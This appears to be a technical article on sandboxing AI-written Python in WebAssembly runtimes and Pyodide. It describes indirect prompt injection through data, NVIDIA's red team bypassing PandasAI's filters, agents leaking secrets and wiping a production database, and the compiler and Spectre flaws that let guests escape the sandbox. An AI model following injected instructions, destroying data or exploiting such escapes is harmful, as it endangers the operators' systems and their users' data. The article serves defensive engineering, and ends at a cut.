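# WebAssembly Runtimes and Pyodide as Server-Side Sandboxes for Model-Written Code

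## Why model-written code needs a sandbox, and what WebAssembly offers

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable low-level instruction format, designed so that a program can access only its own memory and the functions its host provides. Browser makers introduced it in 2017 to run fast code from web pages. Since about 2024, developers have also used it on servers to run programs that AI models write. A server process can run such a program inside itself, without starting a container or virtual machine for each run, and the program should still be unable to read the server's files or memory. For Python, developers can use Pyodide, which is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, or run a different build of the interpreter in a standalone Wasm runtime.

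Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent, meaning a language model that can call tools, and someone asks it to summarise last quarter's sales. Feeding forty thousand rows through the model would be slow and error-prone, so the model writes twenty lines of Python that load the table, group it by region and print the totals. In the simplest design, the application passes this code straight to Python's `eval` function on the server, where it runs with all of the server's permissions. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* starts from this design and treats the `eval` step as a significant risk to the server, the application and its other users.

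### Why the code counts as untrusted

Twenty lines of code can do damage by accident. A loop that never meets its end condition occupies a processor until something stops it. A join on the wrong column can multiply a table's rows until memory runs out, and a clean-up line with the wrong path deletes the wrong directory.

The press has reported larger versions of that last mistake. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer wrote in a Reddit post, which has since disappeared, that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Two months earlier, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Cyera's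 *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. The Reddit post is one person's account and the count comes from a company that sells data security, so these reports don't show how often this happens. Still, they make it hard to argue that a well-meaning model is enough protection.

The other reason for a sandbox is prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which, so anyone who can get text into that stream can try to give the model instructions. The injection is indirect when those instructions are in material the model reads as it works, such as a code repository or the reply of an outside tool. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks indirect injection as the primary threat to coding agents.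 In the sales example, the attacker does not need an account with the company. A customer can put instructions in the table by typing them into the delivery note on an order form, and the model may later follow them when it writes code.

PandasAI, a Python library that answers questions about tables, had a model write code and then ran it in the application's own process. The library blocked certain imports and kept lists of what the code could use. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) records that NVIDIA's AI red team got past these filters and could run arbitrary code. The team's demonstration used an innocent question about the top five countries by sales. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* traces the failure to libraries that the filter allowed. These had imported other libraries that it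 did not allow, and the generated code could reach those through the allowed ones. In July 2024 the maintainers released a fix for the reported example, but in November NVIDIA sent them a new example that still got through. By the time the vulnerability became public in February 2025, they had added security settings and an optional sandbox that runs the code in a container.

That back-and-forth is the usual argument for a sandbox over a filter. A filter has to recognise harmful programs in advance, which is hard because Python has many ways of writing the same thing. A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whether or not the program is harmful. Filters still stop careless attacks, so NVIDIA keeps them as a second line of defence. Asking another model to review the code has the same weakness as a filter, and the reviewer can also be manipulated. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More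 Secure AI Agents*, which draws on six months of attacks on agents, the red team reports that it routinely defeated both safety instructions in the prompt and model reviewers. It found newer models harder to manipulate, but expects that nearly all of them can be defeated with enough time and skill.

The threat model assumes that the program could be anything an attacker might have written, no matter who asked for it or how good the language model is. The risk therefore depends on what the program can reach once it runs.

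### What the sandbox has to limit

Simon Willison develops the open-source data tool Datasette and has tried sandboxes for years. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (June 2026), he asks for limits on memory, processor time, and access to files and the network. NVIDIA's findings suggest that a sandbox on a server with many users should also restrict access to credentials and other people's data.

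- Memory: a script that keeps lengthening a string should hit its own ceiling well before the server runs out.
- Processor time: a script that never finishes has to stop anyway, and the server has to go on answering other requests in the meantime.
- Files: the script gets either no file system or a stated set of files, with reading and writing decided separately.
- Network: an open connection lets injected code send the sales table to a stranger, so the safe default is to allow none and then add the few addresses that a task needs.
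- Credentials: a server process typically holds database passwords and access keys, often in environment variables. Blocking the network does not protect them by itself. Where NVIDIA's testers could not get secrets out over a connection, they coaxed the agent into printing them in its chat reply. A secret is safe only if the script's environment never contains it.
- Other users' data: one server handles many customers, and a variable or temporary file left over from one run must not turn up in the next.

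Total isolation would satisfy every item, but it would be useless because the script has to read the sales table and return a result. Willison's list therefore includes a way for sandboxed code to call selected functions of the application. Each function exposed this way is a point where the sandbox can fail. Even a script that stays within every limit can do harm by adding up the wrong column, or by printing a false total because of an instruction in the data, and no sandbox prevents this.

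### What WebAssembly provides

A Wasm program comes as a module, a file of functions in Wasm's instruction format. Compilers for C, Rust and other languages produce these files. Processors don't execute modules directly, so software called a runtime checks the module, compiles it to the machine's own instructions and runs it. Examples include Wasmtime, which is used on servers, and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js. The guest is the untrusted program inside the sandbox. The host is the process that embeds the sandbox and holds the real files, connections and credentials.

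The guest module and its host interact only through the module's exports and imports. Exports are the functions in the module that the host may call. Imports are the functions that the module needs from outside, and the host has to supply all of them before the module can run. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018), the designers' account of Wasm, states that whoever supplies the imports has full control over the module's capabilities. Wasm has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so a guest with no imports can only compute and return a result.

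The design also restricts memory access. A module reads and writes a single block of bytes, its linear memory. The runtime checks each access against the size of that block, and an access outside it causes a trap, which stops execution immediately and in a well-defined way. The module's code, its call stack and the runtime's own records are stored elsewhere, where the module cannot address them. Rossberg and colleagues conclude from this that even an untrusted module can safely share an address space with other code. Sandboxing code inside a server process depends on that conclusion, which is about the design and holds for a particular runtime only if the runtime compiles every instruction correctly.

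The imports are host functions, so the host decides how much access they give. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict system, ToolPro, in which an agent sends a web service a whole program instead of a long series of separate requests, and the service runs the program in a Wasm sandbox. The program can reach the outside through only one function, and each call must declare whether it reads or changes data. In the experiment, running the program next to the data let tasks finish up to 53.4% sooner and cut traffic on the agent's side by up to 96.1%, which gives a service reason to run a stranger's program on its own server.

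### From the browser to the server

WebAssembly's designers deliberately kept it independent of the browser, but its first uses were on the web. The four major browser makers agreed on a stable first version, and Mozilla scheduled it for the March 2017 release of Firefox, according to Mozilla's *Web Games Platform* (2017). Mozilla's *WebAssembly support now shipping in all major browsers* (2017) reports that all four browsers supported it by 13 November.

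Outside the browser, a WebAssembly (Wasm) module had no standard way to open a file or read the clock. Most Wasm programs then came from Emscripten, a toolchain that turns C programs into Wasm plus supporting JavaScript, so early server runtimes imitated that JavaScript. In March 2019, Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* objected that this turned an internal detail of one tool into an accidental standard. It proposed a deliberate one, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a common set of host functions for files, clocks, random numbers and networking. A WASI guest needs a capability to open a file, not just the file's path. A capability is a handle that grants access to one particular file or directory, and the guest starts with only those the host gives it. Mozilla also warned, and it remains true, that the sandbox protects nothing if the host gives it every capability the host has.

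WASI has moved slowly. According to the WASI Subgroup, the standards group in charge, version 0.2 came out at the end of January 2024. The group's *WASI 0.3* gives 11 June 2026 as the release date of version 0.3.0. Wasm reached version 3.0 in September 2025. Cloud Native Now's *WebAssembly 3.0 Delivers Major Performance and Language Support Upgrades* calls 64-bit memory the main change, because programs previously had to fit into 4 gigabytes.

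### Running Python, in two arrangements

A C program compiles to Wasm directly. Python is harder because a Python program can generate and execute new Python code while it runs, so an interpreter or compiler has to be present the whole time. Developers therefore compile the standard interpreter, CPython, which is written in C, into a Wasm module once and then pass it each script as plain text. The guest is then the model's twenty lines together with the entire interpreter.

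This is bulky, but it limits the damage from memory errors in CPython's C code. In an ordinary process, such an error could endanger everything else in that process, while in a Wasm guest it can corrupt only the guest's own linear memory. Willison relies on this for his own sandbox, which contains 78 lines of C that a coding agent wrote for him, since he says he is not a C programmer. If those lines are badly wrong, he expects the run to fail with an exception and nothing worse. But a script that gains control of the interpreter can still call every function that the module imports, so a rule written in Python and enforced inside the guest adds no real boundary.

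Two ways of running such an interpreter on a server have become common.

| Layer | Python built for WASI | Pyodide on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Script | the model's Python code | the model's Python code |
| Interpreter, as a Wasm module | CPython, or a smaller one such as MicroPython | CPython, built with Emscripten |
| Way out of the guest | WASI functions, plus any that the application adds | Emscripten's JavaScript and Pyodide's bridge between Python and JavaScript, plus any functions that the application adds |
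| Runtime | Wasmtime | a JavaScript engine, usually V8 |
| Host process | the application's own server process | a Node.js or Deno process |
| Operating system | the machine's kernel | the machine's kernel |

The script and the interpreter are the guest, and everything below them is part of the host. Deno, like Node.js, is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser.

The WASI arrangement is older than its use for agents. In February 2023, Willison got a WASI build of Python running inside Wasmtime and called it from an ordinary Python program (*Run Python code in a WebAssembly sandbox*). CPython's developers later raised WASI from tier 3 to tier 2 platform support, starting with Python 3.13, according to *PEP 816*. They skipped WASI 0.2 for lack of time and are going straight to 0.3. Packages such as *LLM WASM Sandbox* on PyPI now offer CPython in Wasmtime specifically for model-written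 code.

Pyodide needs a JavaScript engine because Emscripten's output depends on its supporting JavaScript. It began as a way to run Python in web pages, and NVIDIA's proposal still uses it that way, with the server sending the model's code to run in the user's browser sandbox. This works for drawing a chart but fits badly when the agent needs the result back on the server or works overnight with no browser open. The AI company Cohere published an early server version, Terrarium, a sandbox for data agents whose code repository dates from 24 April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cohere-terrarium*. It runs Pyodide inside a Node.js process and gives the script a file system that exists only in memory, as SourcePulse's *cohere-terrarium* describes. Moving to the server removes the second sandbox that a browser tab provides, and a Node.js process can normally open any file that its user account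 can.

Developers compare both arrangements with three heavier isolation methods that work at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. A container is a group of ordinary processes that have a restricted view of the machine and share its kernel with everything else on it. gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the contained program's requests itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

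### Which parts must be correct

Like every sandbox, a Wasm sandbox depends on some software working as intended. It can contain a hostile script and an interpreter full of bugs, but the runtime's compiler and the host functions have to be correct. A single memory access that the compiler translates wrongly can expose the host's memory to the guest. Each host function, whether it is one of WASI's file functions or an application developer's own helper, has to refuse requests that go beyond what the guest was meant to have. Somebody also has to set limits on time and memory, because Wasm allows a guest to loop forever.

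Running Pyodide on a server adds the JavaScript side to this list: Emscripten's support code, the bridge that passes objects between Python and JavaScript, and the permissions of the surrounding Node.js or Deno process. A sandbox escape occurs when guest code gains access to host memory, files or functions that nobody granted it. In either arrangement, an escape puts the attacker inside the process that embeds the sandbox. If that is the application's main server process, it holds the database password and other customers' data.

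## How WebAssembly confines a program's memory and control flow

A runtime validates a module, compiles it to machine code, instantiates it (gives it memory and connects its imports) and then runs it. Much of the protection comes from validation and compilation, before any of the module's code runs.

### From loading to a trap

Validation type-checks every instruction in the module. Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. For example, `i32.add` takes two 32-bit integers and leaves one. The validator tracks which types are on the stack at each point in each function. If it finds an `i32.add` with a floating-point number on top of the stack, it rejects the whole module. It does the same if an instruction refers to a function or variable that does not exist. A module must declare all its functions and their types when it loads, as WebAssembly's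 *Security* explains, so the validator can do all of this without running the program.

With Python, the validator checks the interpreter's compiled C code but not the model's script. The script needs no separate check because it can only make the interpreter execute instructions that have already been validated. A server can validate and compile the interpreter once and reuse the result for every script.

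Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, then translates the module into equivalent machine code and adds the required run-time checks. Instantiation creates the linear memory, fills it with zeros, copies in the module's initial data and links each import to a host function. The host can then call the module's exports.

A called function runs until it returns or traps. Causes of a trap include an access outside linear memory, an integer division by zero, a call stack that grows too large and a call to a function of the wrong type. According to W3C's *Introduction* to the core specification, the guest's code cannot handle a trap. The runtime reports the trap only to the host, whose process keeps running.

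A Python `except` clause cannot catch a trap, because a trap stops the interpreter as well as the script. A script can catch the error from `1/0` because CPython itself checks for the zero and raises an ordinary exception.

### The arithmetic of linear memory

A load or store in a 32-bit memory forms its address from a 32-bit index, which the program computes as it runs, and a 32-bit offset, which is a constant inside the instruction. When C code reads a field 16 bytes into a record, the index is the record's address and the offset is 16. The specification's rule for loads, which the Lazarus wiki reproduces, is to add the two numbers and trap if the resulting address plus the size of the access exceeds the length of the memory.

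Take a memory of four Wasm pages. Each page is 64 KiB, so the memory has 262,144 bytes, numbered from 0 to 262,143. The guest loads four bytes with an offset of 16:

| Index | Address (index + 16) | Last byte of the access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,120 | 262,136 | 262,139 | in bounds |
| 262,126 | 262,142 | 262,145 | trap |
| 4,294,967,295 | 4,294,967,311 | 4,294,967,314 | trap |

The access at index 262,126 starts inside the memory but would run two bytes past its end. The last row uses the largest possible index. In 32-bit arithmetic its sum would wrap round to 15, a valid address, but the rule does not allow wrapping. The sum of two 32-bit numbers can need 33 bits, so the largest address is just under 8 GiB.

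A compiler can enforce the rule by adding a comparison before every memory access, but programs access memory so often that the comparisons slow them down. On 64-bit machines, runtimes mostly avoid these comparisons by using virtual memory. A 64-bit process has far more addresses than the machine has memory, and it can reserve a range of addresses without assigning memory to them. If the program accesses one of these addresses, the processor raises a page fault. The operating system reports the fault to the runtime, which turns it into a trap.

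For a 32-bit linear memory, the runtime reserves 4 GiB of addresses and makes only the part in use accessible. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind Firefox's SpiderMonkey engine, gives the example of a browser reserving the full 4 GB for a 64 KB memory. Every possible index then falls inside the reservation. Adding the offset can still produce an address past the end, so the runtime adds a guard region of addresses with no memory behind them. In the table above, the second access runs into the first inaccessible page, and the third starts 15 bytes past the reservation, in the guard region. Both cause a page fault, so the code doesn't need to compare the address with the memory's size.

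Wasmtime's configuration reference gives these defaults:

| Setting | 64-bit machine | 32-bit machine |
|---|---|---|
| Address space for each linear memory | 4 GiB | 10 MiB |
| Guard region after it | 32 MiB | 64 KiB |
| Guard region before it | 32 MiB | 64 KiB |
| Room for growth if the memory has to move | 2 GiB | 1 MiB |

With these values, a 64-bit machine can skip almost all bounds checks for ordinary 32-bit memories. CPython's usual Wasm builds have such memories, so this is the normal case for a Python sandbox. Cranelift still has to insert explicit checks in some situations:

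- The memory is 64-bit. An index can then be any address at all, and no reservation is large enough to contain them all.
- The host has set a reservation below 4 GiB, or the machine is a 32-bit one.
- An instruction's offset is larger than the guard region.
- The memory uses one-byte pages, a newer option. Processors protect memory in much larger units.
- The host has turned off the use of page faults for traps.

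Wasm 3.0 includes 64-bit memories, but Wasmtime's reference still describes them as unfinished and little exercised, and they are off by default.

Some hosts deliberately reserve little address space for each memory. According to a Wasmtime project issue (Bytecode Alliance, 2023), address space can limit how many guests exist at once, and memories with explicit checks need little or no reservation. A Linux process on an ordinary x86-64 machine has about 128 TiB of addresses, enough for roughly 32,000 reservations of 4 GiB, so a company running a few hundred scripts at a time will not get near that limit.

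The guard region in front of the memory is there in case a bug in Cranelift makes it treat a large index as a negative number. A correct program can never reach this region, because indices and offsets are never negative. Wasmtime's *Security* still gives its size as 2 GB, which would catch every such mistake with a 32-bit number, but the current reference gives 32 MiB, which catches only those that land close to the memory.

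### Where the program can jump

Wasm has no instruction for jumping to an address, so a guest cannot bypass a bounds check by jumping to the machine instruction just after it. Code is organized in nested blocks, and a branch can only go to the start or end of a block that surrounds it in the same function. If a branch has several possible destinations, they come from a list fixed in the module. The machine code is stored outside linear memory, so the guest cannot write new instructions and run them.

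In an ordinary C program, a function's return address (where execution continues after the function returns) is on the same stack as its local arrays. An attacker who can write past the end of an array may be able to replace that address and take over the program. Wasmtime prevents this attack by keeping return addresses in memory that the guest cannot access.

Function pointers need a run-time check. CPython relies on them heavily, since every Python type has pointers to the C functions that add, compare or print its values. In Wasm, such a pointer is a number that selects an entry in a table of functions. The instruction `call_indirect` takes this number and specifies the type that the function must have. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) gives an example in which the table has four entries and the instruction requires a function with two integer parameters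 and no result. Entries 1 and 3 contain functions of that type, so calls to them succeed. A call causes a trap if it selects entry 0, which contains a function with no parameters, entry 2, which is empty, or any number past the end of the table.

This technique, known as control-flow integrity, is fairly coarse here because the check compares types, and a large program has many functions of the same type. An attacker who changes the number can still redirect the call to another function of that type.

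### Memory errors inside the guest

The runtime checks accesses only against the ends of linear memory, so the guest can read and write anything within it. Suppose the sales script uses a Python package whose compiled C extension has a bug that writes past the end of an array. The write changes whatever comes next in memory, perhaps another Python object, without causing a trap. The sales total may be wrong, or the interpreter may crash. An attacker who knows about the bug may gain control of the interpreter. In all of these cases, the guest still can't access the host's memory.

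Lehmann and colleagues studied whether an attacker can take over a well-meant module by feeding it bad input, which is a separate question from whether a hostile module can harm the host. They found that Wasm can be more vulnerable to this kind of attack than native code. Strings, arrays and any C variable whose address the program uses have to be in linear memory, and the compiler builds a second, unprotected stack there for some of them. About a third of the functions in the programs studied used that stack, and about half of all functions were possible targets of indirect calls whose table index came from linear memory.

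Native programs have defences that linear memory lacks. Linear memory has no inaccessible pages between the stack, the heap and the constants, so an overflow in one can run into the next. The guest cannot mark anything as read-only, so even text constants can change. The layout is also the same on every run, so an attacker does not have to discover it. Lehmann and colleagues built working attacks on example programs in a browser, in Node.js and in a standalone runtime. *WADE* (2026), which proposes a monitor that detects abnormal behaviour in Wasm programs, still lists these defences as missing six years later. It also states that the sandbox prevents direct compromise of the host.

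This is less of a concern for model-written code, because the threat model already treats the script as hostile, but it does affect how a developer should use the sandbox. An interpreter that has run one customer's script may be corrupt in ways nobody can see, so the next customer's script should get a new instance. The host must also distrust every value from the guest, including ones that look fixed in the source code. In one attack that Lehmann and colleagues describe, the attacker overwrites a constant string that the program later passes to a host function, which runs it as code.

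### Leaks through speculative execution

Spectre attacks get around the bounds checks without breaking any of Wasm's rules. A processor predicts which way a branch will go, keeps executing before it knows the outcome, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Since a bounds check is a branch, a processor that wrongly predicts the check will succeed can briefly read data outside the bounds. The discarded work leaves traces, mainly in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. A program that can measure time precisely enough may be able to work out from those traces what the discarded instructions read.

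Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues showed in *Swivel* (2021) that a Wasm guest can make its own code read outside the sandbox during a misprediction, or influence the processor's predictions so that another guest or the host leaks its own data. They attacked Lucet, an earlier server runtime that also used Cranelift. All three of their test attacks worked on an older Intel server processor, and one worked on a newer Intel chip. To keep the tests simple, they gave the attacking code timing and cache instructions that Wasm does not normally offer, but they argue that a determined attacker could manage without these.

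Wasmtime's developers have added what they call basic mitigations for the check on a function table's index and for branches with many destinations. Where a memory has explicit bounds checks, the compiled code also replaces the address with zero if the processor has mispredicted the check. Memories that rely on guard regions have no such step. A developer explained in a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance (2024) that a 32-bit offset lands in the guard region even during a misprediction. That argument assumes that the processor reaches the access in the normal way. Disselkoen and colleagues also demonstrated an attack in which a mispredicted jump lands in the middle of a code block and skips the instructions that keep the address in range. None of Wasmtime's listed mitigations targets that kind of jump.

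Swivel, their modified version of Lucet, was meant to close all of these routes. It compiles the guest into short straight-line blocks, each of which keeps its memory accesses inside the sandbox however execution reached it. Some versions place code at random addresses to make the remaining attacks harder, while others are stricter and deterministic. Disselkoen and colleagues measured Swivel's overhead on SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs, and compared it with that of fences, instructions that make the processor stop speculating.

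| Protection | Slowdown compared with unprotected Lucet |
|---|---|
| Random placement, software only | at most 10.3% |
| Random placement, with Intel security hardware | at most 6.1% |
| Deterministic, software only | 3.3% to 86.1% |
| Deterministic, with Intel security hardware | 8.0% to 240.2% |
| Fences at every branch target | 1.8 to 7.3 times |
| Fences at every load | 7.3 to 19.6 times |

Random placement appears to add little overhead here, but it adds a fixed amount of work for every new sandbox, because the runtime has to copy the guest's code to a new place. In a web server test that filled in an HTML template, throughput fell from 4,810 requests per second to 803 with the software-only random version and to 2,900 with the deterministic one. Running short scripts in a new interpreter each time resembles that test more than SPEC, and a Python interpreter has a lot of code to copy.

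Every version of Swivel except the deterministic hardware one also requires the operator to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. All versions assume that the compiler and runtime are correct and that the host process contains no secrets. An application server with a database password in memory violates the last assumption, so the password should be in a different process from the sandbox, whichever mitigations the runtime has. Separate processes do not remove the problem entirely, since one process can still influence predictions in another, but they stop a guest from directly reading the host's memory during a misprediction.

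*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an attack is practical outside the laboratory. Its target was Cloudflare Workers, a commercial service that runs thousands of customers' programs inside one process on the V8 engine. Cloudflare had already frozen the clock during execution, banned threads and moved suspicious programs into separate processes. The researchers, some of whom work at Cloudflare, used a clock outside the program and read a login token from their own test program at up to 12 bits per second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key takes about 21 seconds. The previous attack on the service read 2 bits per minute.

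Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the weakness against customers. It has since improved its detection and adopted the V8 Sandbox, which limits what mispredicted code can reach. It has also given each customer's memory its own protection key, a processor feature that blocks access to memory with a different key.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a Python sandbox, because neither group tried an attack from one. Attackers on these services can submit their own Wasm or JavaScript and so influence the machine code that runs. In a Python sandbox they control only the script, and the interpreter's machine code stays the same, which probably makes an attack much harder. Pyodide loses some of this protection if the script can reach the JavaScript engine. Schwarzl and colleagues also needed network connections to a clock and a way to run far beyond the normal time limit, so their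 attack would be difficult in a guest that has no network access or precise clock and is stopped after a few seconds.

### A proof about the language

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for controlling AI agents in finance that would run the agents' code in Wasm. It calls Wasm a "mathematically secure sandbox", citing a post on the developer site dev.to, and says the protected call stack makes control-flow hijacking "mathematically impossible".

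According to the official specification (WebAssembly, *Soundness*), the type system guarantees that a valid program reads and writes only its own variables, tables and linear memory, and that its behaviour is always defined. *WebAssembly* (Watt, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the type system is sound. The proof's two main parts are preservation and progress. Preservation means that a correctly typed program stays correctly typed after each step of execution. Progress means that such a program has finished, has trapped, or can take another step.

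The claim about hijacking is wrong even for the language itself. Return addresses are safe, but attackers can hijack a module's control flow through indirect calls, according to the security page on WebAssembly's website. The hijacked program remains inside the sandbox, but that is a weaker guarantee than the one Rashie gives.

The phrase "mathematically secure sandbox" is inaccurate for a different reason. The specification guarantees memory safety "with respect to the WebAssembly semantics", the rules for what each instruction does. Those rules don't cover caches or mispredicted branches, so a Spectre attack can leak data without violating this guarantee. They also describe Wasm instructions, not the machine code that a compiler generates from them and the processor runs. Researchers have built Wasm interpreters that are proven correct, but these are slow, and *Extending Lifetime of Embedded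 Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) describes proving compilers correct as an open question.

A proof about the compiler can go out of date. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports two critical flaws that could let a guest escape the sandbox. One was in a part of Cranelift that researchers had formally verified, but developers had since changed the code without updating the model that the proof was about.

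## Compiler errors that break the memory boundary

Explicit bounds checks and guard regions, the two protections around linear memory, both depend on the compiler. A bounds check works only if it tests the same address that the load uses, and a guard region works only if no load can reach past it. The processor enforces neither condition, so a load with a wrong address can read the host's memory as well as the guest's.

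A miscompilation is a compiler error that produces machine code that behaves differently from the source instructions. Many of the miscompilations recorded in Wasmtime produced a wrong number but left the sandbox intact, while a few let a guest read and write the host's memory.

### How the two compilers choose machine code

Cranelift first turns a module into an intermediate form that doesn't depend on the processor, then picks machine instructions for it, a step called lowering. Developers write these choices as rules in ISLE, a small language that docs.rs' *Crate cranelift_isle* describes as a statically typed language for rewriting terms. Each rule pairs a pattern in the intermediate form with machine instructions. The simplest rules replace an addition with the processor's own addition instruction. Others match combinations of operations. For example, ARM processors can multiply two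 numbers and add a third in one instruction, so a rule can use that instruction wherever the result of a multiplication goes straight into an addition.

Combining operations saves a lot of time when a program accesses memory. Programs constantly read the nth element of an array, whose address is the start of the array plus n times the size of an element. If the elements are 8 bytes long, compilers write the multiplication as a shift left by three bits, since each shift by one bit doubles a number. x86-64 processors, made by Intel and AMD, can do the shift, the addition and the read in a single instruction. A rule that uses this instruction is safe only if it gives the same address as the separate steps would, even when a number grows too large for its 32 bits. Two of Wasmtime's escapes came from rules that were correct for most inputs but not all.

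Winch, Wasmtime's other compiler, has no intermediate form. According to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 35 Brings AArch64 Support in Winch*, it has a handler for each Wasm instruction that emits machine code immediately. When it needs a register and none is free, it saves all the current values to memory. The resulting code is slower, but compilation is fast. Fast compilation can matter to a host that compiles untrusted modules. In a May 2026 discussion archived in Bytecode Alliance's *Stream*, a user reported that they could construct valid modules of about 12 MB that took Wasmtime some 20 seconds and 12 GB of memory to compile. Chris Fallin, a Cranelift developer, replied that anyone who needs compilation time to grow in proportion to module size should almost certainly use Winch.

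Winch's design notes, in Bytecode Alliance's *wasmtime-cli 45.0.1*, also list code that is simple to verify by reading it as a goal. That is reasonable for a security boundary, but Winch had a serious sandbox escape of its own in 2026.

### 35 bits instead of 33

The first of the two faulty rules became public in March 2023. It affected Cranelift on x86-64 with default settings, and OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) gives it a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

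When the guest shifts a 32-bit index left by three and loads from the result, Wasm does the shift in 32 bits and discards any bits that overflow. Adding the instruction's offset then gives an address of at most 33 bits. Cranelift's rule folded the shift into the x86-64 load, which calculates the address in 64 bits, so the three overflow bits were kept and the address could be 35 bits long.

The index 0x38000000 is 0.875 GiB, and multiplying it by eight gives 7 GiB. Truncating that to 32 bits removes 4 GiB, so the correct address is 3 GiB from the start of linear memory, but the compiled code used 7 GiB. At the time, Wasmtime protected 6 GiB from the start of each memory.

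| Index before the shift | Correct address | Address in the compiled code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x08000000 | 1 GiB | 1 GiB | correct |
| 0x28000000 | 1 GiB | 5 GiB | trap in the protected range |
| 0x38000000 | 3 GiB | 7 GiB | outside the protected range |
| 0xFFFFFFFF | just under 4 GiB | just under 32 GiB | outside the protected range |

With a large offset added, a guest could reach about 34 GiB from the start of its memory. If the host placed many guests' memories side by side, the guest could reach another customer's memory. Otherwise, it could reach the host's own data. Wasmtime's default guard region is now only 32 MiB, so the same mistake today would also put the index in the second row past the protected range.

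The fix deleted the faulty rules, so Cranelift now does the shift first, in a 32-bit register that drops the extra bits, and then loads. OSV also lists workarounds for hosts that could not update, including forcing an explicit bounds check on every access, which is slow, and enlarging the guard region to 64 GiB. The larger region limits a process with 128 TiB of address space to fewer than 2,000 guests.

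Any attack that used this flaw before the fix would be hard to detect, because a successful read leaves no trace and a failed one hits unmapped memory and looks like an ordinary trap. The advisory could only suggest searching old modules for the risky combination of instructions and comparing them with any unusual run of traps.

### A check on one address and a load from another

CVE-2026-34971, the April 2026 flaw in Cranelift's formally verified rules, affected 64-bit ARM (aarch64). The Bytecode Alliance traces it to a change in Wasmtime 32.0.0.

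An aarch64 load can also add a shifted index to a base address, but only for certain shift amounts, so the rule has to test the amount before it applies. That test masked the amount incorrectly and ignored bits it should have compared. As a result, it accepted some shifts it should have rejected, and the resulting load used a different address from the one in the guest's program.

The explicit bounds check that a 64-bit linear memory needs still tested the correct address, which was not the address the program used. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the full advisory, describes a case where the correct calculation wraps round to a small number that passes the check, while the load goes to an address much further away. The guest then reads or writes host memory.

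An attack was possible only if the guest used a 64-bit memory and the host had turned off the Spectre mitigations. With the mitigations on, Cranelift does not generate the kind of load that the faulty rule matches. A host could disable them unintentionally, because Wasmtime also turns them off when the host disables the use of page faults for traps.

Published summaries differ on the severity of this bug. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) rates it 7.8, "high", under CVSS version 3.1 and describes the attack as local and complex. RustSec's *Miscompiled guest heap access enables sandbox escape on aarch64 Cranelift* rates it 9.0, "critical", under version 4.0. It describes the attack as simple and possible over a network, and lists the need for special conditions separately.

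The full advisory is more useful than either number. It states that 64-bit memories are on by default, which contradicts Wasmtime's configuration reference. Whichever is correct, a host with default settings was not affected, because the Spectre mitigations are on by default. The usual build of CPython was not affected either, because it has a 32-bit memory.

### Leftover bits in Winch

Wasmtime's developers found CVE-2026-34987 in the same search, which used AI tools. It affects only hosts that have chosen Winch. When Winch keeps a 32-bit offset in a 64-bit register, the upper 32 bits should be zero. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) explains that Winch assumed they were zero when they might not be. A leftover 1 in the lowest of those bits would move an access by 4 GiB, and if all 32 were ones, the offset would be negative and the access would land before the start of the memory.

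The developers' demonstration reached up to 32 KiB before the guest's memory and about 4 GiB after it. Neither guard regions nor explicit bounds checks prevented this, and GitLab warns that variants may reach any address in the process. A read could then leak host data, and a write could let the guest run its own code in the host process. The demonstration worked on aarch64. The same wrong assumption exists in Winch for x86-64, but the developers are unsure whether a guest can exploit it there.

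This flaw is worse than CVE-2026-34971 for the hosts it affects, because the only unusual setting it requires is the choice of compiler. It also suggests that even a simple compiler needs careful checking. Each handler may be easy to read, but whether a register's upper bits are zero depends on what earlier handlers left there.

### Modules too large for the compiler's arithmetic

Three later flaws have to do with size. A jump instruction in machine code encodes the distance to its destination in a fixed number of bits. If the distance doesn't fit, the compiler must use a longer sequence of instructions or give up. If it cuts off the extra bits instead, the program jumps to the wrong place. This breaks Wasm's rule that a branch can only go to a fixed place in its own function, and the guest may skip the instructions that keep its memory accesses in range.

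In October 2026, Wasmtime's developers published two Cranelift flaws and rated both 9.9. CVE-2026-115893 affects branches with a list of destinations on aarch64. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), Cranelift wrote a wrong branch target when the list had more than roughly 256,000 entries. At four bytes each, that many entries take up about 1 MiB, which is about as far as a conditional branch on aarch64 can reach, so the target was probably out of range. CPython's main loop picks a destination for each instruction of compiled Python code, and it needs only a few hundred destinations.

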